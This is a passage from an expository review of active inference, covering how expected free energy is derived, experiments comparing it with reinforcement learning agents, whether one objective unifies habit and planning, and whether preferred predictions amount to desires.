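|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | 0.332 | 0.690 | 0.59 |
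| Risk over states plus ambiguity | 0.376 | 1.155 | 0.69 |

Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice of formula affects behaviour, and in this small case it does. The four formulas agree only if each observation identifies one state, which leaves no hidden state for the agent to seek information about.

The formula for states can be derived by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. But that derivation supports the upper bound, and Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for the formula with information gain. Borrowing from the ordinary model also has limits. If a modeller makes the preferences share both the model's likelihood and its posterior, the preferred states have to match the expected ones. An animal that gave each arm even odds of holding food would then have to prefer even odds. Champion and colleagues find this problem in older presentations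 of the theory, but not in recent ones.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts from physics instead and treats expected free energy as a description of the most likely path of certain systems. Champion and colleagues explain that the four formulas agree there because these systems have almost no random fluctuations. Their ambiguity is therefore close to zero, which makes the ambiguity term redundant. Applications keep the term so that agents seek out places where observations are clear, but keeping it is an added design decision for an agent with a 90% sensor.

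### Priors that depend on the answer

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, get the full objective out of variational free energy by changing the model. They add three *epistemic priors* to it, alongside the preferences:

- Sequences of actions that keep many future states open become more probable.
- States that give clear observations become more probable.
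- Observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the model's unknown parameters become more probable.

Minimising ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model then means minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. The algebra is sound, but the priors are unusual. The third prior multiplies the weight of an observation by $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. If an animal thinks the food is equally likely to be in either arm, seeing the cue gives $D = \ln 2$, so the prior doubles the weight of that observation. Once the animal knows which arm has the food, a second look at the cue gives $D = 0$ and gets no extra weight.

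An ordinary prior is set before inference starts, but the priors that Nuijten and colleagues use depend on the posterior, which the agent is still trying to compute. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that are consistent with the priors those beliefs generate. This is manageable in practice, and gradient descent converged reliably in all of their tests. The derivation is also circular in another way, because in the proof they separate out expected free energy and then choose priors that make the remainder constant. They acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce this result and not to express intuitive preferences.

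A follow-up by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replaces the priors with explicit entropy terms. It also shows that the priors do not by themselves turn inference into planning, which still needs the correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues for choosing a rule that reacts to states. The complete objective adds the following to the free energy of the model with preferences:

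$$\sum_t H[q(a_t \mid s_{t-1})] + \sum_t \Big(2H[q(o_t \mid s_t, \theta)] - H[q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)] - H[q(o_t \mid s_t)]\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, such as the layout of a maze. The agent minimises the total, so entropy terms with a plus sign are penalties and those with a minus sign are rewards. The first sum is the planning correction, which penalises random action. In the second sum, one copy of $H[q(o_t \mid s_t, \theta)]$ penalises ambiguity. The other copy combines with $-H[q(o_t \mid s_t)]$ to reward information about $\theta$. The remaining term rewards a spread of future states and completes the risk term.

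With none of these entropy terms, the agent does ordinary inference. Adding only the planning correction makes it maximise expected reward, and adding all of them makes it minimise expected free energy. In this account, a designer chooses a model, decides which variables the agent controls or observes, and selects the entropy terms. Only the last choice is specific to active inference. The objective doesn't follow from probability theory, which only provides the method for minimising it.

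### Tests in small worlds

A chosen objective can still be a good one, and experiments can compare it with alternatives. In the first paper, Nuijten and colleagues tested agents over 200 episodes in a T-shaped maze with a cue. The agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two agents without those priors never visited the cue and found the reward 48% and 52% of the time. In a second maze, where the agent also had to react to chance events, the agent with epistemic priors again succeeded every time. Sophisticated inference succeeded 94% of the time, and standard expected free energy planning, which compares fixed sequences of actions, succeeded 61% of the time.

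The third task was DoorKey, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nearest squares. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of episodes, as did an agent with only the planning correction, which took fewer steps on average (27.3 against 30.7). An agent using ordinary inference, with neither addition, succeeded in 4%. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that the epistemic priors didn't raise the success rate because the agent saw the key and the door on its way anyway, so it had little reason to make a detour for information.

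The follow-up paper reports 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds with unknown layouts. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes, and one action permanently sharpens its sensors. In RockSample, three rocks may be good or bad, and the agent can check a rock from a distance, sample it, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hazards, and a scan sharpens its sensors for only one step.

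| Terms added to ordinary inference | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and spread of future states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |
| Older method with recomputed priors | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |

The terms for observations account for most of the improvement. In RockSample, only the agent with all the terms checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The others walked straight to the exit. The older method alternated between updating beliefs and recomputing the epistemic priors, and it left out the reward for information about the layout. It did well in Frozen Lake because sharper sensors also reduce ambiguity. It failed in RockSample, but it differed from the full method in both of these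 ways, so we can't tell from this result how much each difference mattered.

The case for the planning correction is weaker here. Every method except ordinary inference included it, so no experiment tested the full objective without it. In the first paper, the agent with epistemic priors lacked the correction but still matched or beat the alternatives.

The baselines also had a handicap in RockSample, because all the methods hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning. None can represent the plan "check this rock, then sample it if it looks good". A reward-seeking planner that could represent this plan would have a reason to check without any bonus, like the animal with two moves. The experiment shows that the information terms make up for a planner's inability to plan around what it will learn, but it doesn't compare them with a planner that can.

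### Learning the world from scratch

In all of these tests, the agents knew the structure of their world and had to work out only a few unknowns. An agent that must learn its whole model has more to gain from curiosity.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent that learns simple video games from pixels, using a model that divides the scene into objects and grows as needed. The agent weighs information gain as well as reward when it plans. The paper compares it with two strong reinforcement learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, over 10,000 steps of play. AXIOM earned at least as much reward as the other two in every game, and often reached most of its final score within 5,000 steps, while they needed nearly all 10,000. These results are good evidence for the whole design, but we can't infer much from them about expected free energy, because AXIOM's model also differs from those of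 the other agents, and the designers of the games deliberately avoided hard exploration problems.

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) reports another experiment, which isolates the information terms. An agent with an untrained neural network model faced four control problems: swinging up a pendulum, driving a car out of a valley, raising the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so it couldn't guide the agent until the agent had found the goal once.

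They compared this agent with a copy that lacked the information terms and with several reinforcement learning agents. PETS plans with a set of learned models, and one version received a bonus for visiting places where those models disagreed. MBPO trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, partly on experience that its model generates. SAC learns a policy from real experience alone. The table gives the average percentage of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode, over ten runs.

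| Agent | Pendulum | Car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| Without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random on three of the problems. It couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the goal, so every plan looked equally good and it stayed near the start. On the cart-pole, the terms made no difference because even random actions often swing the pole upright and reveal the goal. The car problem does little to distinguish the agents. A car that reaches the goal can come to rest there, and random driving does nearly as well as the full agent.

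The agent's curiosity also faded once it had explored. After one episode on the pendulum, the typical information gain was 0.105 in places the agent hadn't visited and 0.038 in places it had. By the tenth episode, the information terms added only about 0.03 per step, while the penalty for missing the goal was 6.9.

Two choices by Nuijten and de Vries make the size of the advantage less certain. They switched from counting successes to measuring time at the goal after running the experiments, because random actions often met the original standard on the acrobot. With the original count, the full agent's lead over PETS with a bonus on the acrobot is not statistically significant. They also gave PETS smaller networks than its designers had used, to match those of their own agent. The comparison with the agent's own copy avoids this second problem and gives the clearest evidence that the information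 terms help.

The formula that did this differs slightly from the standard expected free energy of the last section, which counts only the information that observations carry. This agent also sought information about how its hidden states change, because one of the added epistemic priors contributes a term for it.

The agent also still needs an exploration weight, which is set by the scale of its preferences, as it was for the animal in the maze. One scale worked for all four problems, whereas the best bonus for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. On the three problems where Nuijten and de Vries varied the scale, the agent also succeeded in every run at scales down to a tenth of the original. This is a practical advantage, but they expect larger problems to need a different scale, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference does not.

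Expected free energy is therefore a chosen objective. Its designers decide to value information for its own sake, and their choice of preferences determines how much reward the agent will give up to get it. Inference can then find the actions that best meet this objective. The results on the pendulum and the acrobot are a better argument for accepting the objective than any of the derivations.

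## Does one objective unify model-free and model-based control?

An agent can find the actions that best serve its objective by relying on stored values or by working out the consequences of each action, so choosing an objective does not determine which method it uses.

"Unification" can refer to three different claims. The weakest is that model-free and model-based algorithms can optimise the same objective, which is true but explains little about behaviour. A stronger claim is that habit and look-ahead are terms in a single formula for choosing an action. The strongest is that one process in the brain produces both.

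### One value, stored or computed

In the earlier maze with two forks in a row, the planning rat worked backward from the arms. Its probability of success was 0.525 at the left fork and 0.368 at the right, and the logarithms of these numbers were its soft values. A rat without a model can learn the same numbers by trial and error. It runs through the maze turning at random, keeps a number $z$ for each place, and nudges that number after every move:

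$$z_{\text{new}}(s) = z_{\text{old}}(s) + \alpha\,\big(e^{r} z(s') - z_{\text{old}}(s)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the place it led to, and $z$ is 1 once the run is over. If the left fork's $z$ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a visit to the good arm (reward 0) raises it to 0.55, and a visit to the bad arm (reward −3) lowers it to 0.455. Over many runs, it stays around 0.525. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, classify Todorov's version of this method, Z-learning, as model-free.

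Both rats now turn left with a probability of 0.59. Suppose that the good left arm drops to a reward of −3 and one of the right arms rises to 0, and that both rats find this out without running the maze. The planner recalculates. Its probability of success is now 0.05 at the left fork and 0.68 at the right, so it turns left only 7% of the time. The other rat still has the stored values 0.525 and 0.368, so it keeps turning left 59% of the time until new runs change them. The two rats have had the same objective throughout, but they compute their choices differently, and the devaluation test detects that difference.

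A result from Rosas and colleagues helps explain why model-free and model-based control can so easily share an objective. They show that values obey a Bellman recursion whenever three things are compatible: how the world changes, how returns add up, and how the agent combines uncertain outcomes. All three are features of the problem and don't depend on whether the agent estimates the values from experience or calculates them.

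Some proponents of active inference would reject the shared objective. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods such as Q-learning optimise a function of states, whereas free energy is a function of whole beliefs about states, so maximising value is suboptimal by Bayesian standards. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the distinction between model-free and model-based control matters less than the one between "belief-free" and "belief-based" choice. A belief-free agent needs only the current state to pick an action, while a belief-based agent, such as an owl that doesn't know where the mouse is, also has to account for its own uncertainty.

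That distinction is useful, but it doesn't replace the one between model-free and model-based control. The reinforcement learner mentioned earlier, which stores a value for each belief, is belief-based and model-free. A chess program that searches ahead is model-based, but it has no uncertainty about the state of the board because none of it is hidden. Friston and colleagues accept that beliefs can be treated as states, but object that the calculation soon becomes intractable because beliefs vary continuously. This is a good practical reason to look for another method, but it doesn't show that the two approaches must have different objectives.

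### A map that outlasts the goal

Piray and Daw's own proposal, *linear reinforcement learning*, falls between storing values and searching a tree. The agent has a *default policy*, a rule $\pi^d$ that gives each action some probability whatever the current goal is. It may depart from the default, but it pays a control cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy that it adopts and the default, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The idea extends KL control, with the default in the place of the free dynamics. The best policy is then

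$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^d(a \mid s)\; e^{v(s_a)/\lambda}$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $v$ is its value, net of control costs. The values come from a single matrix multiplication:

$$e^{v/\lambda} = M P\, e^{r/\lambda}$$

The vector $r$ holds the rewards at the possible goals, and $P$ holds the probability of stepping from each non-goal state directly to each goal. The matrix $M$, the *default representation*, records how closely the non-goal states connect to one another under the default policy, including the costs along the way.

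In the two-fork maze, with an even default policy and no cost for running, the row of $MP$ for the starting point is 0.25 for each of the four arms. Weighting the exponentials of the rewards by these numbers and adding them gives 0.446, and the logarithm of that, −0.81, is the value of the starting point. When the rewards change, the agent puts the new ones into the same formula and gets the same answer as a planner would. It has already done most of the planning and stored the result in $MP$, which encodes the structure of the maze but not the rewards in the arms.

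An older proposal, the *successor representation*, also stores a map of future visits, but the map assumes the agent's current policy, so it can mislead the agent when a new goal would change later choices. Suppose a rat usually turns right, and when it does turn left, it always goes on to the better of the two left arms. A large reward now appears in the other left arm. The rat's map gives that arm almost no chance of a visit, so turning left looks no better than before. People in an experiment with this design often changed their first choice immediately, and so did Piray and Daw's simulated agent. Piray and Daw also tested the agent on decision trees seven levels deep with random costs, and its average cost over 100 simulations was close to the lowest possible.

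The approximation runs into the luck problem again because it treats the agent as able to choose the next state, which is fine in a maze but wrong where chance intervenes. Piray and Daw describe a task in which one first move leads to a state where both actions give +10 or −10 with equal probability. With $\lambda$ at 1 and an even default, the method values that state at 9.3, although its expected reward is 0, so it picks the wrong first move. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make the same mistake or take longer while they fall back on slower planning. In 2021 they knew of no test of this prediction.

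The default can also produce habits. Piray and Daw let it drift towards the agent's own past choices, and trained an agent for 1,000 episodes to reach one goal in a building with four rooms. When they moved the goal within the same room, the trained agent did better than one with an even default. When they moved it to another room, the trained agent tended to enter the old room first. A large enough reward outweighs the control cost, so the agent could still leave, whereas an agent running purely on stored values would be stuck there. The same trade-off fits the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They make fewer errors when money is at stake.

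These graded habits are evidence about an agent's objective, but only weak evidence about whether it plans. Piray and Daw point out that the habits come from the control cost alone, so they would also appear in model-free methods with the same cost, such as Z-learning.

### Habits as a prior over policies

Active inference puts habit and look-ahead into one formula, the earlier rule for choosing among policies (sequences of actions). The prior $E$ represents habit, the expected free energy $G$ represents look-ahead, and a precision $\gamma$ sets how heavily $G$ counts:

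$$P(\pi) \;\propto\; e^{\ln E(\pi) - \gamma G(\pi)}$$

Suppose a habitual policy has a prior of 0.9 and a poor score of 2, while its rival has a prior of 0.1 and a score of 0. At a precision of 1, the habit's weight is 0.9 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.122 against 0.1 for the rival, so the agent follows the habit with probability 0.55. At a precision of 2, the habit's weight falls to 0.016 and the probability to 0.14. The two policies are equally likely at a precision of about 1.1.

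The prior itself comes from counting. A prior of 0.9 might stand for nine past uses of the habit and one of the rival. After 90 more uses of the habit, the prior is 0.99 and the balance shifts:

| Precision | Probability of the habit, prior 0.9 | Probability of the habit, prior 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

This has the same shape as Piray and Daw's formula, with the default policy as the prior and $1/\lambda$ as the precision.

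The sum also suggests when an animal switches between planning and habit. In the 2016 scheme of Friston and colleagues, the agent infers its precision, which falls when the available policies score poorly on average. An agent with no promising plan therefore relies more on habit. Testing this prediction requires a way to measure precision other than observing which policy the animal chooses.

Friston and colleagues tried the idea in a simulated T-maze with a cue. The agent could make two moves and chose among ten fixed sequences and one habit, a rule that gives the next state from the current one regardless of context. It learned the habit by observing its own behaviour. When the food was always in the same arm, the habit gradually took over. It included a visit to the cue, which was no longer needed, because the agent had learned the habit from early trials in which the agent was still unsure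 where the food was.

After 48 trials, Friston and colleagues made the agent prefer the neutral outcome to the food. The habit persisted, and each repetition strengthened it. When they made the change after only 16 trials, the agent switched immediately, before sampling the devalued food. The simulation reproduces the contrast between heavily and moderately trained rats. A policy prior can therefore produce this pattern, but the simulation does not show that rats have such a prior.

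A policy prior also differs from model-free control in what it learns from. In the earlier example, the sated rat turned left, found nothing it wanted, and lowered its stored value from 0.91 to about 0.82. A rat that counts its own choices would raise its count for "left" from nine to ten on the same run. An unrewarded choice therefore weakens a model-free habit but, taken by itself, strengthens a habit learned by counting choices. An experiment that made animals repeat an unrewarded action could in principle distinguish them, and a theory needs both kinds of learning to explain both effects.

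This makes it hard to accept a further claim by Friston and colleagues, that if habits are model-free, then model-free learning emerges from model-based behaviour and can't arise without it. The claim holds for their agent, which had to plan before it had any behaviour to copy. But a rat that starts with random turns and updates stored values doesn't need a planner to learn from, so whether animals always plan first is an empirical question.

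One reason to have habits is to avoid the work of planning, but the sum as written needs a score for every policy before the agent can compare them. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo, 2019) addresses this by having the agent store results for reuse, which lets it switch from deliberation to habit and back. If the agent in the table stores its answer of 0.55, it can skip the calculation next time, but the answer goes out of date when the agent's preferences change, just as a model-free agent's stored values do. Both the saving and the inflexibility therefore depend on when the agent computes the terms, which the formula doesn't specify.

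Ordinary habits may fit the sum less well. *Generative models of living development* argues that a habit can organise action before the agent has represented any options to choose from. Someone who reaches for a light switch that was moved last year has hardly weighed two policies. A theorist could still describe the reach as a policy with an overwhelming prior, but the sum would then include a rival policy that the person never considered.

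### What does a habit predict?

The prior $E$ contains no outcomes, so at a precision of zero the agent follows the habit nine times in ten regardless of what it prefers to observe. If goals are preferred predictions, this habit may not be goal-directed.

One reply is that the habit is itself a prediction. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* describes the generative model as including beliefs about "how I will behave". An agent that expects to turn left fulfils that expectation by turning left. In the 2016 model the prediction also has sensory content, because the agent forecasts its next observation by averaging over its policies. It then picks the action that best produces that observation. A habit with a high probability dominates the forecast.

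So the habit does involve a prediction, but not necessarily a preferred one. After the devaluation, the simulated agent predicted that it would go to the food and went, although its prior preferences favoured the neutral outcome. If we called the food "preferred" simply because the agent acts to get it, every action would reflect a preference by definition, and the theory could no longer describe the conflict between habit and preference that the simulation was meant to show.

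The habit might still derive a goal from its history, since the agent began going to the food when it did prefer food. A cached plan has this kind of history because the agent once evaluated it, but a count of past actions need not. If an experimenter blocked the right arm for a month, the rat would build up a strong prior for turning left that had never reflected any preference between the arms.

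### Plans that cannot react

The other term in the sum is supposed to provide model-based control. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020; journal version 2023), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues examine when it performs as well as the best reward-maximising planner. They use *Bellman optimality* as their standard. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman-optimal if no other rule earns more expected reward from any state at any time.

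Such a rule comes from *backward induction*. The planner first finds the best action for every state in which it might make its last decision. It then moves to the second-to-last decision, assuming it will take the best action afterwards, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this procedure yields every Bellman-optimal rule and no others, so a scheme that plans differently can be optimal only where it gives the same answers.

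Their results on active inference assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding, and that it infers the current state exactly. They also take the limit in which the preferences become infinitely sharp, putting all their probability on the most rewarding states. Under these conditions they prove the result mentioned earlier, that the standard scheme is generally optimal only one step ahead, while sophisticated inference is optimal over any finite number of steps.

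The standard scheme falls short because it scores fixed sequences. Take the earlier rat that could walk to a bowl holding food 70% of the time, or to a fork where a light shows which arm has the food. Give food a reward of 1, no food a reward of 0, and the preferences a sharpness $\beta$ of 10. Counting only the final outcome, the options score as follows:

| Plan | Chance of food | Expected free energy |
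|---|---|---|
| Go to the bowl | 0.7 | 2.39 |
| Go to the fork, then take an arm chosen in advance | 0.5 | 4.31 |
| Go to the fork, then follow the light | 1 | 0.00 |

The last plan isn't a sequence of actions, because its second move depends on what the rat sees. The standard scheme leaves this plan out and sends the rat to the bowl. Sharper preferences don't help, because the scheme still doesn't include the plan.

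Sophisticated inference fills the gap by defining the score recursively. For a rat that can see which state it is in, the score of an action is

$$G(a_t \mid s_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)\,\|\,C(s_{t+1})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[G(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

where the average in the last term covers only later actions that themselves have the lowest score in the state the agent has reached. The standard scheme also combines the scores of all the sequences that start with a given action, so futures that the agent would never choose can influence its next move. In the sharp limit, the recursion becomes backward induction. If several actions tie on reward, the agent takes the one that leaves it with the widest spread of future states.

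With infinitely sharp preferences, active inference uses information that doesn't help to earn reward only to break ties between equally rewarding options, so it matches the ideal planner by giving up most of what distinguishes it. The theorem also covers only the model-based side of the supposed unification, since backward induction is purely model-based planning and the proof doesn't address agents that learn values from experience. Even the recursive scheme may not match the ideal planner in practice, because the published version doesn't generally infer states exactly, as Da Costa and colleagues note.

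Active inference does not require listing action sequences. Nuijten and colleagues obtain a joint belief over states and actions, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Their agent can therefore react to the state it reaches, which helps explain why it did better than planners with fixed sequences in the maze with chance events.

### The two-step task

Psychologists have used experiments to study whether one process in people produces both kinds of control, mostly with the *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In the version that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes, a participant first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but each choice sometimes leads to the other screen. The participant then makes a second choice, which may or may not be rewarded. The chances of a reward drift over time,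 so the participant has to keep learning.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant goes left, reaches the yellow screen through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner raises the stored value of "left" and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner infers that yellow is now worth visiting and that going right is more likely to lead there.

Most people's choices show a mixture of model-free and model-based control, so the usual model is a hybrid. It values each first choice by a weighted average of the model-based and model-free values, with weight $w$ on the model-based one. Suppose the best option is worth 0.4 on green and 0.7 on yellow, and that left leads to green and right to yellow 70% of the time, with the destinations swapped otherwise. The model-based value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 for left and 0.61 for right. If the stored model-free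 values are 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right, right has the higher hybrid value only when $w$ is above about 0.45.

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, compared this hybrid with active inference on four public datasets. Their active inference model keeps a probability distribution over how often each second-stage option is rewarded, while the hybrid keeps a single number. The active inference model also adds a bonus for more informative options, lets beliefs about neglected options fade, and includes a fixed tendency to repeat the last first-stage choice. The table gives the estimated share of participants whom active inference described better, under two standard measures of fit, the AIC and the BIC. Both penalise extra parameters, but the BIC does so more heavily.

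| Dataset | Participants | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.41 and 0.50 | 0.65 and 0.66 |

Active inference clearly performed best on the first two datasets, which cover 45 of the 278 participants. On the others, the two measures give conflicting results. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters of the active inference models didn't improve the fit enough there. This is puzzling, because the stricter measure favoured active inference.

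Participants in the first two datasets had received fuller explanations of the task, presented as a story, and they behaved in a more model-based way. Within these datasets, active inference also did best for the most model-based individuals, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63. In the other two datasets, many participants tended to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded, regardless of the transition. This is the usual sign of model-free control, and the hybrid reproduced it while active inference did not. The habit term couldn't produce this pattern because it repeats the last choice whether or not it was rewarded.

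So the active inference model did well where there was little model-free behaviour to explain. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn its habits, or add a component like the model-free half of the hybrid model. Either might fit better, but the second would bring back two systems within active inference.

The results are also weaker evidence for expected free energy than the fits suggest. About half of the participants seemed sensitive to information, and in the first two datasets people often left a screen after a few visits regardless of the rewards, as if to check on the other one. The active inference model reproduced this pattern only weakly, even in simulations based on the participants most sensitive to information. Much of the model's advantage seems to come from learning with probability distributions. Versions of it in which beliefs about neglected options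 didn't fade did badly. The hybrid had no such fading, although earlier studies had found that forgetting improves reinforcement learning models of this task. Comparing the active inference model with a hybrid that included forgetting would have been a stronger test.

The way the model looks ahead also matters. It scores a first choice by adding up the scores of both options on each screen, where lower is better. Suppose the options on green score 0 and 4, and both options on yellow score 1.5. The sum favours yellow (3 against 4), although the best option is on green. The hybrid uses the best option on each screen instead. Sophisticated inference would too, so these data don't test that recursive scheme. Gijsen and colleagues call their study a proof of principle, and note that the two-step task wasn't built to separate curiosity from reward-seeking, since people learn most about the options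 they choose for their payouts.

### One formula, several brain systems

Even a perfect fit to choices would not show whether the brain uses one system or two, because two systems whose outputs are added together can produce the same choices as one. Piray and Daw warn against inferring a single neural system from their unified computation. Learning a map, predicting states and overriding a strong impulse may involve different parts of the brain. Friston and colleagues make a similar division, linking the state estimates used in planning to the hippocampus and those used in habits to the cerebellum, the parietal cortex and part of the striatum.

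The neural evidence that Piray and Daw discuss concerns the map. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Derdikman and colleagues found that the firing patterns changed when walls forced rats to run back and forth in a hairpin pattern, but stayed much as they were in an open field when rats were trained to run the same route without walls. A map built on the default policy should behave like this, while a successor representation should change with the route. The finding supports a stored map that doesn't depend on current behaviour, but any purely spatial map would also fit the result, and the experiment doesn't test whether habits use the map.

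Dopamine responses offer a more direct test of whether one signal serves both reward and information. In the 2016 scheme, dopamine bursts signal a rise in the precision of the agent's beliefs about its policies. Friston and colleagues therefore predict a burst after a mildly unpleasant outcome that resolves uncertainty about the situation. If dopamine signals only reward prediction errors, an outcome that is worse than expected should produce a dip. Friston and colleagues knew of no test of this prediction when they made it.

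## Are preferred predictions desires?

In the last section, a simulated agent kept going to food that it no longer preferred, because it expected itself to go there. It seems natural to say the agent had lost a desire but kept a habit. But some supporters of active inference think a complete theory of action doesn't need desires.

Most philosophers of action explain what people do by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, a man goes to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes that the kitchen has some. This is the *Humean theory of motivation*, named after David Hume. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum state it as three claims: explaining why somebody does one thing in order to achieve another takes both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires can motivate. "Desire" here covers any attitude in favour of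 something, from a craving to the judgement that an action is a duty.

The argument against the Humean theory is short:

1. An agent's predictions explain everything that it does.
2. Predictions are a kind of belief.
3. So we don't need desires to explain action.

Someone who accepts this argument can still say that agents sometimes change the world to fit their minds. Junker and colleagues note that opponents of the Humean theory often accept both directions of fit and hold that a belief can have either. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* describes how this could work in a predictive mind, where higher-level predictions about the best way to reduce error determine whether the agent revises its model or acts.

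### A mind without goals

In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark discussed a "desert landscape" view of the mind, which includes predictions but no goals or reward signals. Clark resisted the view, though Friston has sometimes endorsed it. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) opposes it and quotes a reply in which Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark deny that desires differ in any essential way from predictions. If they are right, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later.

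Friston's best argument is the scope of the *free energy principle*, which says that we can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimising surprisal. The description fits bacteria and birch trees as well as brains, so it could connect psychology with the rest of natural science. Theories of movement and of economic choice would become special cases, and we would no longer need concepts such as utility.

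This is a good reason to look for a common description, but it doesn't show that the description leaves nothing out. The law of gravity covers both a falling cat and a falling stone, but only the cat turns over to land on its feet. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. On the first, minimising free energy is the mechanism by which systems persist, which would eliminate desires if no such mechanism could contain them. On the second, systems merely behave as if they minimised free energy. The mechanism can then differ between a rock, an oil drop and a human being, and the human one may include desires.

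Clark (2020) argues instead, in *Beyond desire?*, that predictions can fill the role of desires. In this account, a desire works like the predictions that move an arm, and its strength depends on the prediction's precision. Such predictions can be about events a second or ten years away. Someone who predicts finishing a marathon in spring may also predict a run tomorrow morning, and in the morning they will predict the feel of tying their shoes. The account is attractive because ordinary desires are nested in the same way.

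It isn't quite the eliminative argument, though, because in that argument predictions are beliefs, whereas Clark writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". If some predictions play the role of desires, people do have desires, and Clark has explained what they consist of. Similarly, the discovery that water is H₂O explained what water consists of and didn't show that there was no water.

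Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld add feelings to the account. As Krupnik (2025) summarises their view in *Born to act*, a desire is an action that the agent predicts in view of what its surroundings offer, and feelings regulate the precision of that prediction. Because feelings partly register the state of the body, they link how appealing an action is to bodily needs. This helps explain why a café can be inviting one day and not the next, even if a passer-by's beliefs about it haven't changed. On this view, the content of a prediction doesn't by itself determine how strongly it motivates the agent.

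Krupnik argues that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary. The brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own internal goal states, which active inference treats as predictions. But the same reasoning would leave the brain with no beliefs about the outside world either. And even if everything it desires is internal, a cold body's estimate of 35 degrees is still a different thing from its target of 37.

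Krupnik's distinction between motivation and desire is more useful. A bacterium's receptors drive its movement directly, so it is motivated without wanting anything. A honeybee can put off acting, for example by watching another bee's dance to the end before it flies off to forage. Krupnik reserves "desire" for the motivation behind deliberate, conscious and emotional decisions, which require this ability. On this account, desires exist, but agents produce many actions, including most habits, without them.

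### What is probable and what is valuable

In reply to the desert landscape view, Yon and colleagues argue that explaining behaviour requires two kinds of state, one that tracks what is probable and one that tracks what is valuable to the agent. Neither has to be conscious or take the form of a sentence, so patterns of activity in sensory and reward systems would qualify.

Their main example is reaching for a mug. One state cannot represent both that the hand is at the person's side and that the person wants it on the mug. Active inference deals with this by giving less weight to the senses until the movement has made the prediction true. But people can watch their hand as it moves and correct its path when something unexpected disturbs it, which is hard to do when the senses have less weight. Yon and colleagues object only to a theory in which no level of the nervous system separates belief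 from desire. They accept that some levels may not, and that the spinal cord, for example, might simply carry out predictions about the muscles.

They also point to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some people with an addiction feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even though they expect no pleasure from it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. In both cases, the urge doesn't seem to match what the person believes the action will do.

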